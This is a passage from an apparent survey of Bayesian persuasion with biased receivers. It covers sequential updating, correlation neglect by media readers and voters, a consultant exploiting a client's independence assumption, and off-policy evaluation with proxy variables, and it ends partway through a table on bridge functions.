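Updating on two messages in sequence gives the same result as updating on both at once, for all priors and messages, only if α is 1. In sequence, α is applied twice to the prior and once to the first message, which has become part of the prior by the time the second arrives. The value of β doesn't matter, because it applies once to each message either way. A judge who only underweights evidence, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, needs a likelihood ratio of 49/9 to convict at the standard prior. Two messages with ratios of 7/3 each have the same effect on her as one with 49/9.

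Kobayashi proves that the standard prosecutor gains from a second message if and only if α is below 1. When α is above 1, an empty first message would move the judge further from conviction. The prosecutor can avoid this by sending his best single message first. That leaves her belief at 0 or 0.5, and an empty second message changes neither.

But a defence lawyer could exploit the same judge. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the judge grants bail if she puts the probability of guilt at 0.1 or less. With one message, the lawyer can get bail for about 88% of defendants. If he instead sends two messages that carry no information, the probability she assigns to guilt falls from 0.3 to 0.155 and then to 0.033, so she grants bail to everyone.

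Kobayashi's main theorem covers all persuasion problems at once. The sender's best payoff is the same with one message and with two, in every problem, if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. The theorem applies to rules with a distortion function that meet four conditions:

- Her belief changes continuously with the prior and the correct posterior.
- Different correct posteriors lead her to different beliefs.
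- She never rules out a state that a Bayesian would still consider possible.
- Her belief after proof of a state does not depend on where she started.

One direction of the theorem is straightforward, because under a divisible rule the sender can merge any two messages into one without changing either party's final beliefs. To prove the other direction, Kobayashi uses problems in which the receiver does best by reporting exactly what she believes, and the sender's payoff can be any continuous function of this report. If two messages can produce a pattern of beliefs that one cannot, the sender benefits from producing it under some payoff of this kind. This proves that the rule is divisible up to a linear adjustment, and the fourth condition rules out that adjustment.

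Conservative updating fails the fourth condition, since proof of guilt moves the first judge's belief in guilt to 0.475 from one starting point and to 0.606 from another. A second theorem replaces this condition with the requirement that empty messages change nothing, and applies only to senders who care about the receiver's action and not about the state. Timing then never matters if and only if the rule satisfies a weaker form of divisibility, which allows the linear adjustment. Conservative updating fails this weaker condition too, so some sender of this kind always gains from a second message.

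Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, reach a similar result with a different method. They also assume that empty messages change nothing, but they need no condition on what happens after proof. They let the sender's payoff depend in almost any way on both his own correct belief and the receiver's distorted one, which covers a sender who pays for the information he produces or needs it for his own decision. In this wider class of problems, sending several messages instead of one never helps the sender if and only if the updating rule is divisible.

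### If the judge waits for all the evidence

All these gains depend on the judge applying her rule afresh after each message. If she instead pools the evidence, works out the correct posterior and distorts it only once, the sender never gains from splitting his evidence. Two proofs of guilt then persuade her no more than one does, and the conservative judge's belief stays at 0.475. The judge who neglects base rates convicts at most 75.8% of defendants, however many empty messages she hears.

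In an example from Cripps, a passenger at a bus stop doesn't know how good the service is. Suppose she is conservative. If she updates her belief after every minute without a bus, she eventually becomes almost certain that the service is bad. If she waits an hour and updates only once, her belief that the service is good can't fall below χ times its original value.

A judge may therefore have a reason to choose when she updates. The conservative judge does better if she updates after each message, because she then convicts the guilty and makes few or no mistakes. The judge who neglects base rates does better if she waits until the prosecutor has finished.

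Azrieli and Das defend the usual assumption by arguing that a person's latest belief already reflects everything she has learned, so she needs nothing else to interpret the next message. They also cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which this was not true for a large fraction of subjects.

Azrieli and Das mention a third possibility, in which the judge distorts her belief after every message but always pulls it towards her original prior. The belief of the conservative judge with a weight of 0.75 then never exceeds 0.475, so no amount of evidence will make her convict. They expect that this can make it harder for the sender to gain from several messages, and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

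Presenting evidence in instalments can also make persuasion easier. In the standard case with χ = 0.5, the prosecutor's best single message gets 42.9% of defendants convicted and proves the rest innocent, but the judge still believes the rest are guilty with probability 0.15. If he then sends a second message about the defendants he has cleared, he can raise the conviction rate to 44.6% when she anchors on her latest belief, or to 47.2% when she anchors on her original prior. The second rate is higher because her belief is pulled back towards 0.3, so weaker evidence is enough to convict.

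## Receivers who overlook a dependence: a media owner's readers and a consultant's client

A conservative judge treats a second proof of guilt as news because she never fully absorbed the first. A judge who applies Bayes' rule without error can also count evidence twice, if she doesn't realise that two reports share a source. The source is then a hidden confounder:

report 1 ← source → report 2

Economists call her mistake correlation neglect. She knows how reliable each report is, but she assumes the reports are independent given the state. A receiver can make a similar mistake about the state, treating two aspects of it as unrelated when they are related. The sender can exploit both mistakes, but only the mistake about reports gives him almost unlimited power.

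### Copies of one report

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a sender who designs *K* reports together and commits to how they depend on the state and on each other. If report *i* alone would take the receiver to the belief μᵢ, all the reports together take her to a belief in state ω proportional to

μ₁(ω) × … × μ_K(ω) / μ₀(ω)^(*K*−1).

Each μᵢ already includes the prior μ₀, so the formula divides out the *K* − 1 extra copies. Equivalently, she multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of every report.

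Suppose the standard prosecutor calls *K* experts who all read from the same laboratory report, and the judge thinks that each ran a separate test. A report with likelihood ratio *L* then has the effect of one with *L*^*K*. To convict, she needs a combined ratio of 7/3, so the report itself needs only (7/3)^(1/*K*). The prosecutor can therefore incriminate every guilty defendant and a share (3/7)^(1/*K*) of the innocent, which gives a conviction rate of

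0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(1/*K*).

| Identical reports | Convictions per 100 defendants | True probability that a convicted person is guilty | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 0.396 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 89.1 | 0.337 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 0.318 | 35.7 |

With ten copies, the report should raise the judge's belief in guilt only from 0.3 to 0.318, but she updates on each copy as if it were new evidence and arrives at 0.5. As the number of copies grows, the conviction rate approaches 100%, although only 30% of defendants are guilty.

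The two-copy policy is risky for the prosecutor because a judge who knows that both experts read from one report will acquit everyone. Under the textbook policy, a judge convicts 60% of defendants whether or not she would notice such a connection. He should therefore use two copies only if he is at least 79% sure that she will miss it. Even a judge who misses it at first could discover it by comparing the experts' results. Each expert incriminates exactly as many defendants as she expects, but the two never disagree, although she expects them to do so about 32% of defendants.

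### Making readers believe the opposite of the truth

The prosecutor wants the same belief whether or not the defendant is guilty. Levy and colleagues prove that identical copies are enough for any sender with a single target belief. The sender picks a report that moves the correct posterior slightly toward the target and repeats it until the receiver reaches it. Bayes-plausibility hardly restricts such a report, because a rare message in the other direction balances it. In the ten-copy example, the prosecutor clears only 5.7% of defendants.

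Some senders want receivers to hold different beliefs in different states. Suppose a media owner also speculates in shares of a bank that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. He profits by trading against his readers when they are at least two-thirds sure of the wrong state. With one outlet that is right two-thirds of the time, he misleads them a third of the time. With two identical outlets that readers treat as independent, each can be less accurate, and he misleads them about 41.4% of the time.

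The owner can't mislead readers more than half the time, however many copies he prints. Copying a report exaggerates their response but doesn't reverse it. A report that makes them trust a bank must therefore appear more often when the bank is sound than when it is unsound. If he uses the report to mislead them about 60% of unsound banks, he must also publish it for more than 60% of sound ones, so he can mislead them about fewer than 40% of sound banks.

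He can do better by making his outlets disagree. Suppose he has three, each of which must be right two thirds of the time. When a bank is sound, he uses two patterns equally often:

- All three outlets call it sound.
- Two outlets, chosen at random, call it unsound, and the third calls it sound.

When the bank is unsound, he does the reverse. Each outlet is right in 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of cases, as readers expect. The outlets split two to one half of the time. Readers then cancel one report against its opposite and act on the remaining one, which is false, so they end up two-thirds sure of the wrong answer.

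The owner has to let each outlet tell the truth fairly often, and he does this mostly by having all three report it together. The readers learn little more from three true reports than from two, so the third does him almost no harm, but it still counts in full towards the accuracy of the outlet that prints it. When he lies, he uses the smallest majority of outlets that will work.

### The full-manipulation theorem

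Levy and colleagues show that a sender with enough outlets can do this for any number of states and any beliefs. He chooses a target belief for each state, and as *K* grows, the probability that the receiver ends up arbitrarily close to the target approaches 1 in every state. The construction with *n* states is as follows:

1. Each outlet can publish *n* different reports, one in favour of each state. It publishes the true one with probability *a* = 1/*n* + 1/√*K* and each false one with probability *b* = 1/*n* − 1/((*n* − 1)√*K*). With many outlets, each is therefore only slightly better than a guess.
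2. The sender works out how many reports of each kind would produce his target. The receiver's belief in a state is proportional to its prior times (*a*/*b*) raised to the number of reports in its favour. He solves this for the numbers and rounds them.
3. He produces this mixture as often as the accuracy of the outlets allows, and chooses at random which outlet publishes what.
4. In the remaining cases, all the outlets publish the same report. He sets how often they agree on each state so that every outlet has exactly the accuracy promised in step 1.

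The last step matters less as *K* grows. Because *a*/*b* is close to 1, a single report has little effect, but a small surplus among thousands of reports can move the receiver's belief anywhere. The mixture in step 2 therefore contains nearly equal shares of all the reports. Step 1 also requires an outlet that publishes each report about equally often, so the mixture needs hardly any correction.

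With 10,000 outlets, the owner makes each one right 51% of the time. To mislead readers about a sound bank, he has 5,009 outlets call it unsound and 4,991 call it sound. The 18 extra false reports make readers about 67% sure that the bank is unsound. If he misled readers every time, each outlet would be right in only 49.91% of cases. He raises this to 51% by having all 10,000 outlets tell the truth in 2.2% of cases and misleading readers in the other 97.8%.

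| Outlets | Accuracy of each | How often readers believe the opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2, identical | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 3, coordinated | 66.7% | 50% |
| 10, coordinated | 60% | 66.7% |
| 100, coordinated | 60% | 78.4% |
| 10,000, coordinated | 51% | 97.8% |

The last two rows use the accuracy from step 1, which simplifies the proof but is not the owner's best choice for a given number of outlets. With 100 outlets that are right 52.9% of the time, the owner could mislead readers 88.9% of the time.

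Each outlet must be only weakly informative, for two reasons. If outlets proved the state, they could never contradict each other, so the sender could not mix true and false reports. And the more accurate the outlets are, the more often he has to let them report the truth. But their accuracy must not fall towards chance too quickly as he adds outlets. If it did, he would need a large majority of false reports to persuade readers, and he could produce that majority only some of the time.

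The theorem implies that the sender can get almost as much as if he could choose the receiver's belief in each state. The proof assumes that his payoff doesn't depend on an action she would take only at one exact belief, since he can bring her belief close to a target without quite reaching it. Levy and colleagues describe their model as a worst case, because the sender can commit fully, has as many reports as he likes, and faces a receiver who perceives no correlation. They leave open what he could do if she perceived some.

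Coordinated lies also backfire if the reader knows the owner's whole policy. In the scheme with three outlets, two reports of "unsound" and one of "sound" occur only when the bank is sound, so she would always know the truth.

### Why no distortion function describes these readers

Under a distortion function, the receiver holds the same belief whenever the correct posterior is the same. If the judge hears the standard prosecutor's best report once, she correctly believes in guilt with probability 0.5. If two experts read out the same report, the correct posterior is still 0.5, but she multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3 twice and believes in guilt with probability 0.7. No distortion function can describe her updating, because the same correct posterior leads her to two different beliefs.

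In the bank example, readers believe the bank is sound with probability 8/9 when all three outlets call it sound, but with probability only 1/3 when two of the three call it unsound. Anyone who knows the policy can infer from either pattern that the bank is sound, so the correct posterior is 1 in both cases.

If the prosecutor could use only *K* identical copies, a distortion function would exist, and the judge would follow Grether's rule with an exponent of *K* on the evidence and 1 on the prior. With two copies, she would convict exactly as many defendants as the judge with an exponent of 0.5 on the prior does after one report. But the prosecutor chooses how many copies to make, so the exponent reflects his policy as much as her reasoning.

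Azrieli and Das, in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, contrast correlation neglect with the rules they study. A receiver who neglects correlation interprets a single report correctly, whereas all of their receivers' mistakes about a series of messages come from mishandling individual messages. The order of the reports matters to a conservative judge but not to a judge who neglects correlation, who would reach the same conclusion if she got them all at once. She is also easier to exploit, since five copies of one report are enough to make her convict 89.1% of defendants, while no series of messages can make a conservative judge convict more than 72%.

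### An owner with a few established outlets

Real media owners usually have a limited number of outlets and can't change those outlets' reputations at will. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Moreno de Barreda, Levy and Razin (2017) study such an owner, who wants to bias readers in one direction. His best strategy is to make good news negatively correlated across his outlets and bad news positively correlated. His power grows with the number of outlets he owns, but readers' limited attention restricts it.

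Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, work out the same strategy for a political campaign. Suppose a policy is good or bad with equal probability, and a campaign controls four outlets that are each right 75% of the time. Readers know this accuracy but think the outlets are independent. Their belief that the policy is good depends on how many of the four reports are favourable:

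| Favourable reports | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the policy is good | 1.2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |

The third favourable report raises readers' belief that the policy is good by 40 percentage points, and the fourth raises it by less than 9. So if the policy is good, the campaign always arranges exactly three favourable reports. If the policy is bad, each outlet can be favourable in only a quarter of cases. The campaign groups these favourable reports so that three outlets are favourable a third of the time and none is favourable otherwise. It also groups the unfavourable reports, because readers who have already seen three are hardly affected by another.

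The readers' belief averages 90% when the policy is good and about 31% when it is bad, or 60.4% overall. A Bayesian's belief would average 50%, whatever the campaign did. With more outlets of the same accuracy, the campaign can push the readers' average toward 75% but no further. The full-manipulation theorem does not apply here, because it assumes the sender can make each outlet less accurate as he adds more.

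A rival campaign that addresses its own supporters in the same way moves their average belief to 39.6%. The two camps agreed at the start and are now nearly 21 percentage points apart.

Levy and colleagues also consider swing voters, who read everything and support the policy if they think it is probably good. A single campaign can mislead these voters even without correlation neglect. Under the strategy above, they support a bad policy a third of the time and so make the wrong choice in 16.7% of cases. Bayesian voters would do the same, because three favourable reports make the policy 75% likely to be good.

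Neglect matters once two campaigns compete. Bayesian voters would learn the truth, since neither campaign could hide what the other revealed. Voters who neglect correlation just count reports, and each campaign tries to tip the count. If a campaign predictably published one or two favourable reports, its rival could plan around that, so both choose the number partly at random. Levy and colleagues assume that voters resolve a tie correctly, perhaps by looking into the matter themselves. The probability that they make the wrong choice is then

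2*n*(1 − *p*)² / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the total number of outlets and *p* their accuracy. With two outlets on each side and an accuracy of 75%, this is 8.3%, and it rises towards 12.5% as both sides add outlets. If the outlets really were independent, the figure would be 5.1% with four outlets, and it would fall towards zero as their number grew.

Competing campaigns therefore protect these voters better than a single campaign would, but not as well as independent outlets would. Moreno de Barreda and colleagues report that splitting up a media conglomerate always benefits readers, even if all the new owners share its bias. But owners with opposing interests may make the news less informative.

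### A consultant whose client treats profit and sustainability as unrelated

The media owner's readers misunderstand how reports are related. In Senkov and Kerman (2025), *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, the receiver understands the sender's reports perfectly but overlooks how two aspects of the state are related.

A company hires a consultant to assess a project. The client, who runs the company, wants to continue the project if it is profitable and terminate it otherwise. The consultant wants to continue it if it is sustainable and terminate it otherwise. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision is the one they want and 0 if not. Both know that the project is profitable with probability 0.30 and sustainable with probability 0.35. The probability that it is both is 0.15, but a naive client assumes that profitability and sustainability are independent and calculates it as 0.30 × 0.35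 = 0.105.

The consultant commits to how often he will recommend continuing each kind of project. The best policies for a Bayesian and a naive client are:

| Project | True probability | Naive client's probability | Recommends continuing to a Bayesian | Recommends continuing to a naive client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 | 100% | 100% |
| Sustainable and loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 | 100% | 100% |
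| Unsustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 | 33% | 72% |
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0% | 0% |

Without advice, the client terminates every project and is right 70% of the time. She follows a recommendation to continue only if she thinks at least half of the recommended projects are profitable. The consultant would like to recommend exactly the sustainable projects, but more of those lose money than make it. To keep the recommendation credible, he has to add some profitable projects that are unsustainable. For a Bayesian client, adding a third of them is enough, because 0.15 + 0.15/3 = 0.20. The naive client thinks sustainable projects lose money more often than they do, so the consultant has to add 72% of the profitable unsustainable projects.

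He could instead stop recommending some of the sustainable projects that lose money. With a Bayesian client, this would work equally well. But the naive client overestimates how common unsustainable profitable projects are by a factor of 1.3, and sustainable loss-making ones by only 1.225. Either concession gives up one correct decision per project, so the consultant makes the one that impresses her more.

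The client's mistake lowers the consultant's payoff from 0.95 to 0.892 and raises her own from 0.70 to 0.758. The sum is 1.65 in both cases, because he always recommends what they both want when their interests agree, and exactly one of them gets their way when their interests conflict.

### When the client gains from her mistake

Senkov and Kerman prove that the naive client gains if and only if assuming independence makes her underestimate the probability that her interests and the consultant's agree. Here she puts this probability at 0.56, but it is 0.65. Because she overestimates the conflict, the consultant has to make more concessions to persuade her.

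With two binary aspects, she underestimates agreement whenever profitable projects are more likely than others to be sustainable. If they are less likely to be sustainable, she overestimates agreement and loses. The table below keeps the overall rates of profit and sustainability fixed and changes only how often they occur together. The middle row is Senkov and Kerman's example, and the other two are invented.

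| Probability of both | Consultant, Bayesian client | Consultant, naive client | Bayesian client | Naive client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.85 | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.892 | 0.70 | 0.758 |
| 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.834 | 0.70 | 0.636 |

In the top row, most sustainable projects are profitable, so the consultant can get everything he wants from a Bayesian client by recommending all the sustainable projects and no others. A naive client would never accept this, because she thinks sustainability is unrelated to profit. She would still put the recommended projects' chance of a profit at 0.30 and terminate them.

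In the bottom row, the client would do better to ignore the consultant and terminate everything. The consultant's best policy is also of the other kind, in which he recommends no unsustainable projects and only 43% of the sustainable ones that lose money. The client believes half of the projects he recommends are profitable, but only about a third are.

Senkov and Kerman also consider a client with any other wrong prior. If she thought that her interests and the consultant's could never conflict, she would follow every recommendation, and he would get everything he wanted.

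### Why only one of these mistakes removes the limits on persuasion

The naive client has a distortion function, like the judge who starts from a wrong prior but otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly. In the original example, her odds that a sustainable project is profitable are 4/7 of what they should be. The factor stays at 4/7 no matter how many reports the consultant writes or how he coordinates them, because the prior enters her calculation only once.

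Readers count the same evidence again with each additional report. If ten outlets carry the same story with likelihood ratio *L*, readers' odds are too high by a factor of *L*⁹. With twenty outlets, the factor is *L*¹⁹. The sender chooses the number of reports and therefore the size of the mistake. By making the outlets contradict each other, he can also choose the direction of the mistake separately in each state.

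He has no such control over someone with a wrong prior. Suppose the bank speculator faces a reader who knows his whole policy but starts from the wrong probability that the bank is sound. If she starts out at least two-thirds sure that it is sound, he can convince her that it is unsound only with reports that are more common for unsound banks. If she starts out less sure, he can convince her that it is sound only with reports that are more common for sound banks. Either way, the argument about identical copies applies, and he can't mislead her more than half the time. Levy and colleagues point to a similar example by Alonso and Câmara, in which the sender also can't fully manipulate a receiver with a wrong prior.

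## A safety manager, workers of unknown type and past records

The media owner and the consultant know exactly what their receivers get wrong, but a new safety manager at a warehouse may know much less about his workers. He has records of what earlier managers told the workers and what the workers then did, and he wants to predict how a different policy would perform before trying it. An unrecorded trait, such as how much each worker trusts management, may have influenced both the managers' choices and the workers' responses.

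Venkatesh S. and colleagues propose a method for a sender in this position. It combines a model of repeated persuasion with a causal inference technique that uses proxies for the hidden trait.

### A trait that never changes

In their model, a sender meets a receiver of fixed type *z*, which only she knows, in a series of rounds. Each round runs as follows:

1. A new state occurs, independently of the earlier ones, and the sender sees it. Only he knows how often each state occurs.
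2. He picks a signalling policy from a finite list, announces it and sends a message according to it.
3. The receiver updates her belief and takes the action she expects to be best for her.
4. Both get their payoffs.

The receiver's new belief *b*ᵢ follows the distribution

*p*(*b*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ₋₁, *ρ*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *z*, *π*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ₋₁, *ρ*ᵢ₋₁ and *a*ᵢ₋₁ are her belief, payoff and action in the previous round, *q*ᵢ is the message and *π*ᵢ is the policy. The sender doesn't know this rule. If he did, he could plan around it, as he does with a judge whose bias he knows. A Bayesian who knew how often each state occurs would ignore the earlier rounds, because the states are independent. This receiver doesn't know, so her last belief and payoff can stand in for what she has learned.

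Venkatesh S. and colleagues illustrate the model with a warehouse. The state is the day's demand and the kind of packages the workers must move. The safety manager sends messages to the workers' devices that range from "extremely cautious" to "at ease". A risk-averse worker may take a cautious message to mean that demand is high, while a risk-seeking one may give it little weight. The example includes no data or simulation.

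### The same problem as a decision process

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of someone who makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. It has a hidden state, which changes from step to step in a way that depends only on its last value and on his action. He sees an observation that depends on the hidden state, and he collects rewards. Venkatesh S. and colleagues rewrite their persuasion problem in this form by treating the receiver as part of the sender's environment:

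| POMDP | Persuasion problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The history, the current state, the receiver's last belief and her type |
| Observation | The history and the current state |
| Action | The signalling policy for this round |
| Reward | The sender's payoff |

The history contains all earlier states, policies, messages and actions, and the receiver's payoffs.

By their Theorem 1, the two problems are equivalent, so a best strategy for the POMDP is also a best way to choose signalling policies. They prove this by checking that the next hidden state depends only on the present one and the chosen policy, and that the sender has the same strategies in both problems. To find his best strategy, the sender still has to know what each strategy would earn him. Estimating this from records produced under somebody else's strategy is called off-policy evaluation.

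### Records that favour the worse policy

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the workers trust management and half distrust it. The manager wants workers to comply with safety instructions and can use signalling policy A or B. Past managers could tell roughly who trusted them and used B mainly for those workers, but they never recorded which workers were trusting.

| | Trusting workers | Distrustful workers | All workers |
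|---|---|---|---|
| Would comply under A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Would comply under B | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Received B in the past | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A is better than B for both types. But the compliance rates in the records are

B: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

B looks better because the workers who received it were already more willing to comply. A new manager who believed the records would use B for everyone and expect 68% compliance, but he would get 50%, which is less than the old managers' overall rate of 55%.

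*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar problem with workplace inspections. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces with past accidents or informal complaints. Such accidents and complaints may reflect weak management, which also affects the risk of injury.

The regulator in the drug trial could subtract the bias because she knew how the company assigned patients. The new manager doesn't know how his predecessors chose, and more records of the same kind won't help him. The records would look the same if all workers were alike and complied 42% of the time under A and 68% under B. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, define non-identifiability in general as two causal models fitting the same data but implying different effects.

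### A correction with two proxies

*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows that two proxies for the hidden variable can be enough to recover the effect, even if their accuracy is unknown.

Suppose each worker's file contains a supervisor's note from her first week and a questionnaire she filled in when hired. Each document is either favourable or unfavourable to management. The note matches her type 90% of the time and the questionnaire 70%. Among workers of the same type, the two documents are unrelated to each other, to the policy and to compliance. The manager knows neither the types nor these percentages.

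Take all the workers who received A and have the same kind of note, and let θ be the share of them who are trusting. Then

compliance rate = 0.3 + 0.6θ

share of favourable questionnaires = 0.3 + 0.4θ.

Both are straight lines in θ, so if we plot compliance against favourable questionnaires, we also get a straight line. The manager can't see θ, but he can see two points on this line, one for workers with a favourable note and one for the rest. The same is true for B:

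| Policy and note | Complied | Favourable questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| A, favourable note | 71.5% | 57.7% |
| A, unfavourable note | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| B, favourable note | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| B, unfavourable note | 38.5% | 42.3% |

Among all workers, 50% of the questionnaires are favourable. If everyone received A, this would still be true, because the policy doesn't affect the questionnaire. So the manager reads the line for A at 50%:

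0.316 + (0.715 − 0.316) / (0.577 − 0.311) × (0.5 − 0.311) ≈ 0.60.

The line for B gives 0.50 in the same way, so he recovers both true values.

For more than two types, Miao and colleagues use matrices. Let *U* be the hidden type, *Z* the note, *W* the questionnaire, *x* the policy and *y* compliance. Because *W* depends only on the type, and *y* only on the type and the policy,

P(*W* | *Z*, *x*) = P(*W* | *U*) × P(*U* | *Z*, *x*)

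P(*y* | *Z*, *x*) = P(*y* | *U*, *x*) × P(*U* | *Z*, *x*).

Solving the first equation for P(*U* | *Z*, *x*), substituting it into the second and averaging over the types gives

P(*y* if everyone receives *x*) = P(*y* | *Z*, *x*) × P(*W* | *Z*, *x*)⁻¹ × P(*W*),

which contains only recorded variables. The inverse exists only if each proxy has at least as many possible values as there are types and is related to the type.

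One proxy is not enough here. If the manager compared A and B among workers with the same note and averaged the results, he would estimate 51.6% for A and 58.4% for B. These estimates are closer to the truth than those from the raw records, but they still rank the policies in the wrong order, even though the note is right nine times in ten.

The manager can check from the records whether the two proxies are related under each policy, but not whether they are unrelated among workers of the same type, because he doesn't see the types. If the workers filled in the questionnaire after the policy took effect, and A made favourable answers 10 percentage points more common among both types, the method would give 52.5% for A and 57.5% for B, and he would choose the wrong policy again. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) suggests replacing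 the questionnaire with outcomes from before the treatment, which a later policy cannot affect, and the note with variables from after the outcome. In the warehouse, the later variable would have to be one that compliance doesn't change, which rules out a disciplinary record.

Weak proxies also magnify sampling error. With a questionnaire that is right 70% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the overall share of favourable answers moves each estimate by 1.5 points. If it were right only 55% of the time, the same error would move each estimate by 6 points.

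### Proxies over several rounds

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, extend the method to POMDPs. The hidden state keeps producing observations, so the previous observation can play the part of the note and the current one that of the questionnaire. Let *y*ₜ be the observation at step *t* and *u*ₜ the action, and write *Y*ₜ for the full list of possible observations, so that probabilities form a matrix. The superscript *b* marks quantities estimated from the records. The distribution of the reward under a new strategy is

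P(*r*ₜ) = Σ Π × Pᵇ(*r*ₜ, *y*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *Y*ₜ₋₁) × *W*ₜ × … × *W*₀.

The sum runs over all possible records, and Π is the probability that the new strategy would choose the actions in that record. Each later weight matrix repeats the two-proxy correction for one step:

*W*ₜ = Pᵇ(*Y*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *Y*ₜ₋₁)⁻¹ × Pᵇ(*Y*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁ | *u*ₜ₋₁, *Y*ₜ₋₂).

Tennenholtz and colleagues require invertible matrices, one extra observation from before the first step, and at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

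Theorem 2 of Venkatesh S. and colleagues applies this formula to persuasion, shifted by one step because the sender's payoff comes after the receiver acts. The theorem would let the sender evaluate any strategy from old records, but both its purpose and its assumptions are problematic.

### When ordinary reweighting is enough

The receiver's type does not affect the state, so it is not a common cause of the message and the state, unlike presence in the building, which was a common cause of the fibres and guilt.

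Venkatesh S. and colleagues define every strategy, including the one behind the records, as a choice based on the history and the current state, both of which are in the records. A worker's type may have shaped her earlier responses, and these may have led a manager to change his policy, but comparing workers with the same history accounts for this. The type is then hidden but is not a confounder, so the sender doesn't need proxies.

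Suppose past managers had seen only the supervisor's note and used B for 80% of workers with a favourable note and 20% of the others. The raw records would still make B look better, with 64.4% compliance under B and 45.6% under A. But the new manager could correct for this, without knowing which workers trust him, by weighting each record by the inverse of how often workers with that note received that policy. A worker who received A would count five times if the note was favourable and 1.25 times if it was unfavourable. The weighted records would give the true compliance rates of 60% for A and 50% for B.

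The same reweighting works over several rounds if past managers sometimes chose each policy that the new strategy would use after the same history. The sender's payoff depends only on the state and the receiver's action, which are both in the records. Proxies are needed when past managers acted on something they didn't record, as in the compliance example. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026), explicitly allows for this case.

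Even without confounding, a long series of rounds can require a very large number of records. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves this with two corridors that look identical. An agent walks along one of them, and gates along the way can switch it to the other. The task is to work out where an agent who never uses a gate would end up. Only records in which the agent used no gate help, and each additional step makes them a third rarer, even though the agent in the records had at least a one in six chance of taking any action at any step. Answering correctly 90% of the time takes 43 records with 4 steps and 143,982 with 24. Seven new trials of the strategy of never using a gate would be enough at any length. The bound applies to every method of estimation, so proxies of the same kind cannot avoid it.

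### Matrices without an inverse

Theorem 2 doesn't help where past managers did act on unrecorded impressions, because it requires its matrices to have inverses and the model's definitions rule this out.

Suppose there are two states, two policies, two messages and two actions. Each round then multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 16. The worker's payoff adds no further factor, because the state and her action determine it. If a worker has one of two types and one of three beliefs, each observation is compatible with six hidden states, one for each combination of type and belief.

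| Completed rounds | Possible observations | Possible hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 192 |
| 2 | 512 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 49,152 |

Only a square matrix can have an inverse, but the theorem requires inverting a matrix with 192 rows and 2 columns, which links the hidden states after one round to the observations before it. The matrix that links the observations at the same two times isn't square either, with 32 rows and 2 columns. Venkatesh S. and colleagues make this second matrix square by putting the observations from all rounds into one long list. But an observation from one round can't occur in another, so most of the matrix's rows contain only zeros, and it still has no inverse.

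Neither more data nor a more sophisticated kind of inverse would help, because a trusting worker and a distrustful one with the same history always produce the same observation. The observation therefore can't serve as a noisy measurement of what the history doesn't reveal about the worker's type.

The extra observation from before the first round is also missing. Venkatesh S. and colleagues suggest using the uniform belief with which every receiver starts. But that belief is the same for everyone, as if a supervisor wrote the same note about every worker, so the manager would have only one point for each policy and could not fit a line.

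### Choosing the policy after seeing the state

This sender, unlike the standard one, sees the state before he announces a policy, which matters if the receiver takes the announcement at face value.

The standard prosecutor would gain nothing, because his best policy already gets as many convictions as possible from each group, guilty and innocent. Suppose he can also distinguish two equally common groups of innocent defendants, the left-handed and the right-handed. If he sees that the defendant is innocent and left-handed, he announces a policy that incriminates all guilty defendants, 6/7 of innocent left-handed ones and no innocent right-handed ones. If the defendant is innocent and right-handed, he announces a policy that swaps the two innocent groups. Under either policy, the judge calculates that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, so she convicts. The prosecutor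 gets 90% of defendants convicted. With three equal groups of innocent defendants, he could get everyone convicted.

If the judge knew how the sender picked his policies, she would treat the choice of policy as part of the message, and he would be back to 60%. Commitment therefore holds only if the sender commits to the whole strategy in advance and the receiver knows it. In the model, the judge's updating rule responds to the policy the sender announces but not to how he chose it.

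This also affects what a new manager can learn from the records. Suppose his predecessors announced a strict policy only on dangerous days. Workers may have learned to treat the announcement as a warning. If the new manager announced the same policy every day, workers would stop treating it as a warning and would respond less than they did in the records. Correcting for hidden types does not solve this problem, because the workers' updating rule has changed.

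### Bridge functions

Venkatesh S. and colleagues mention bridge functions as a possible improvement. A bridge function gives a score to each value of a proxy in such a way that the average score of any type equals the outcome for that type. In the compliance example, the scores are:

| Policy | Favourable questionnaire | Unfavourable questionnaire |
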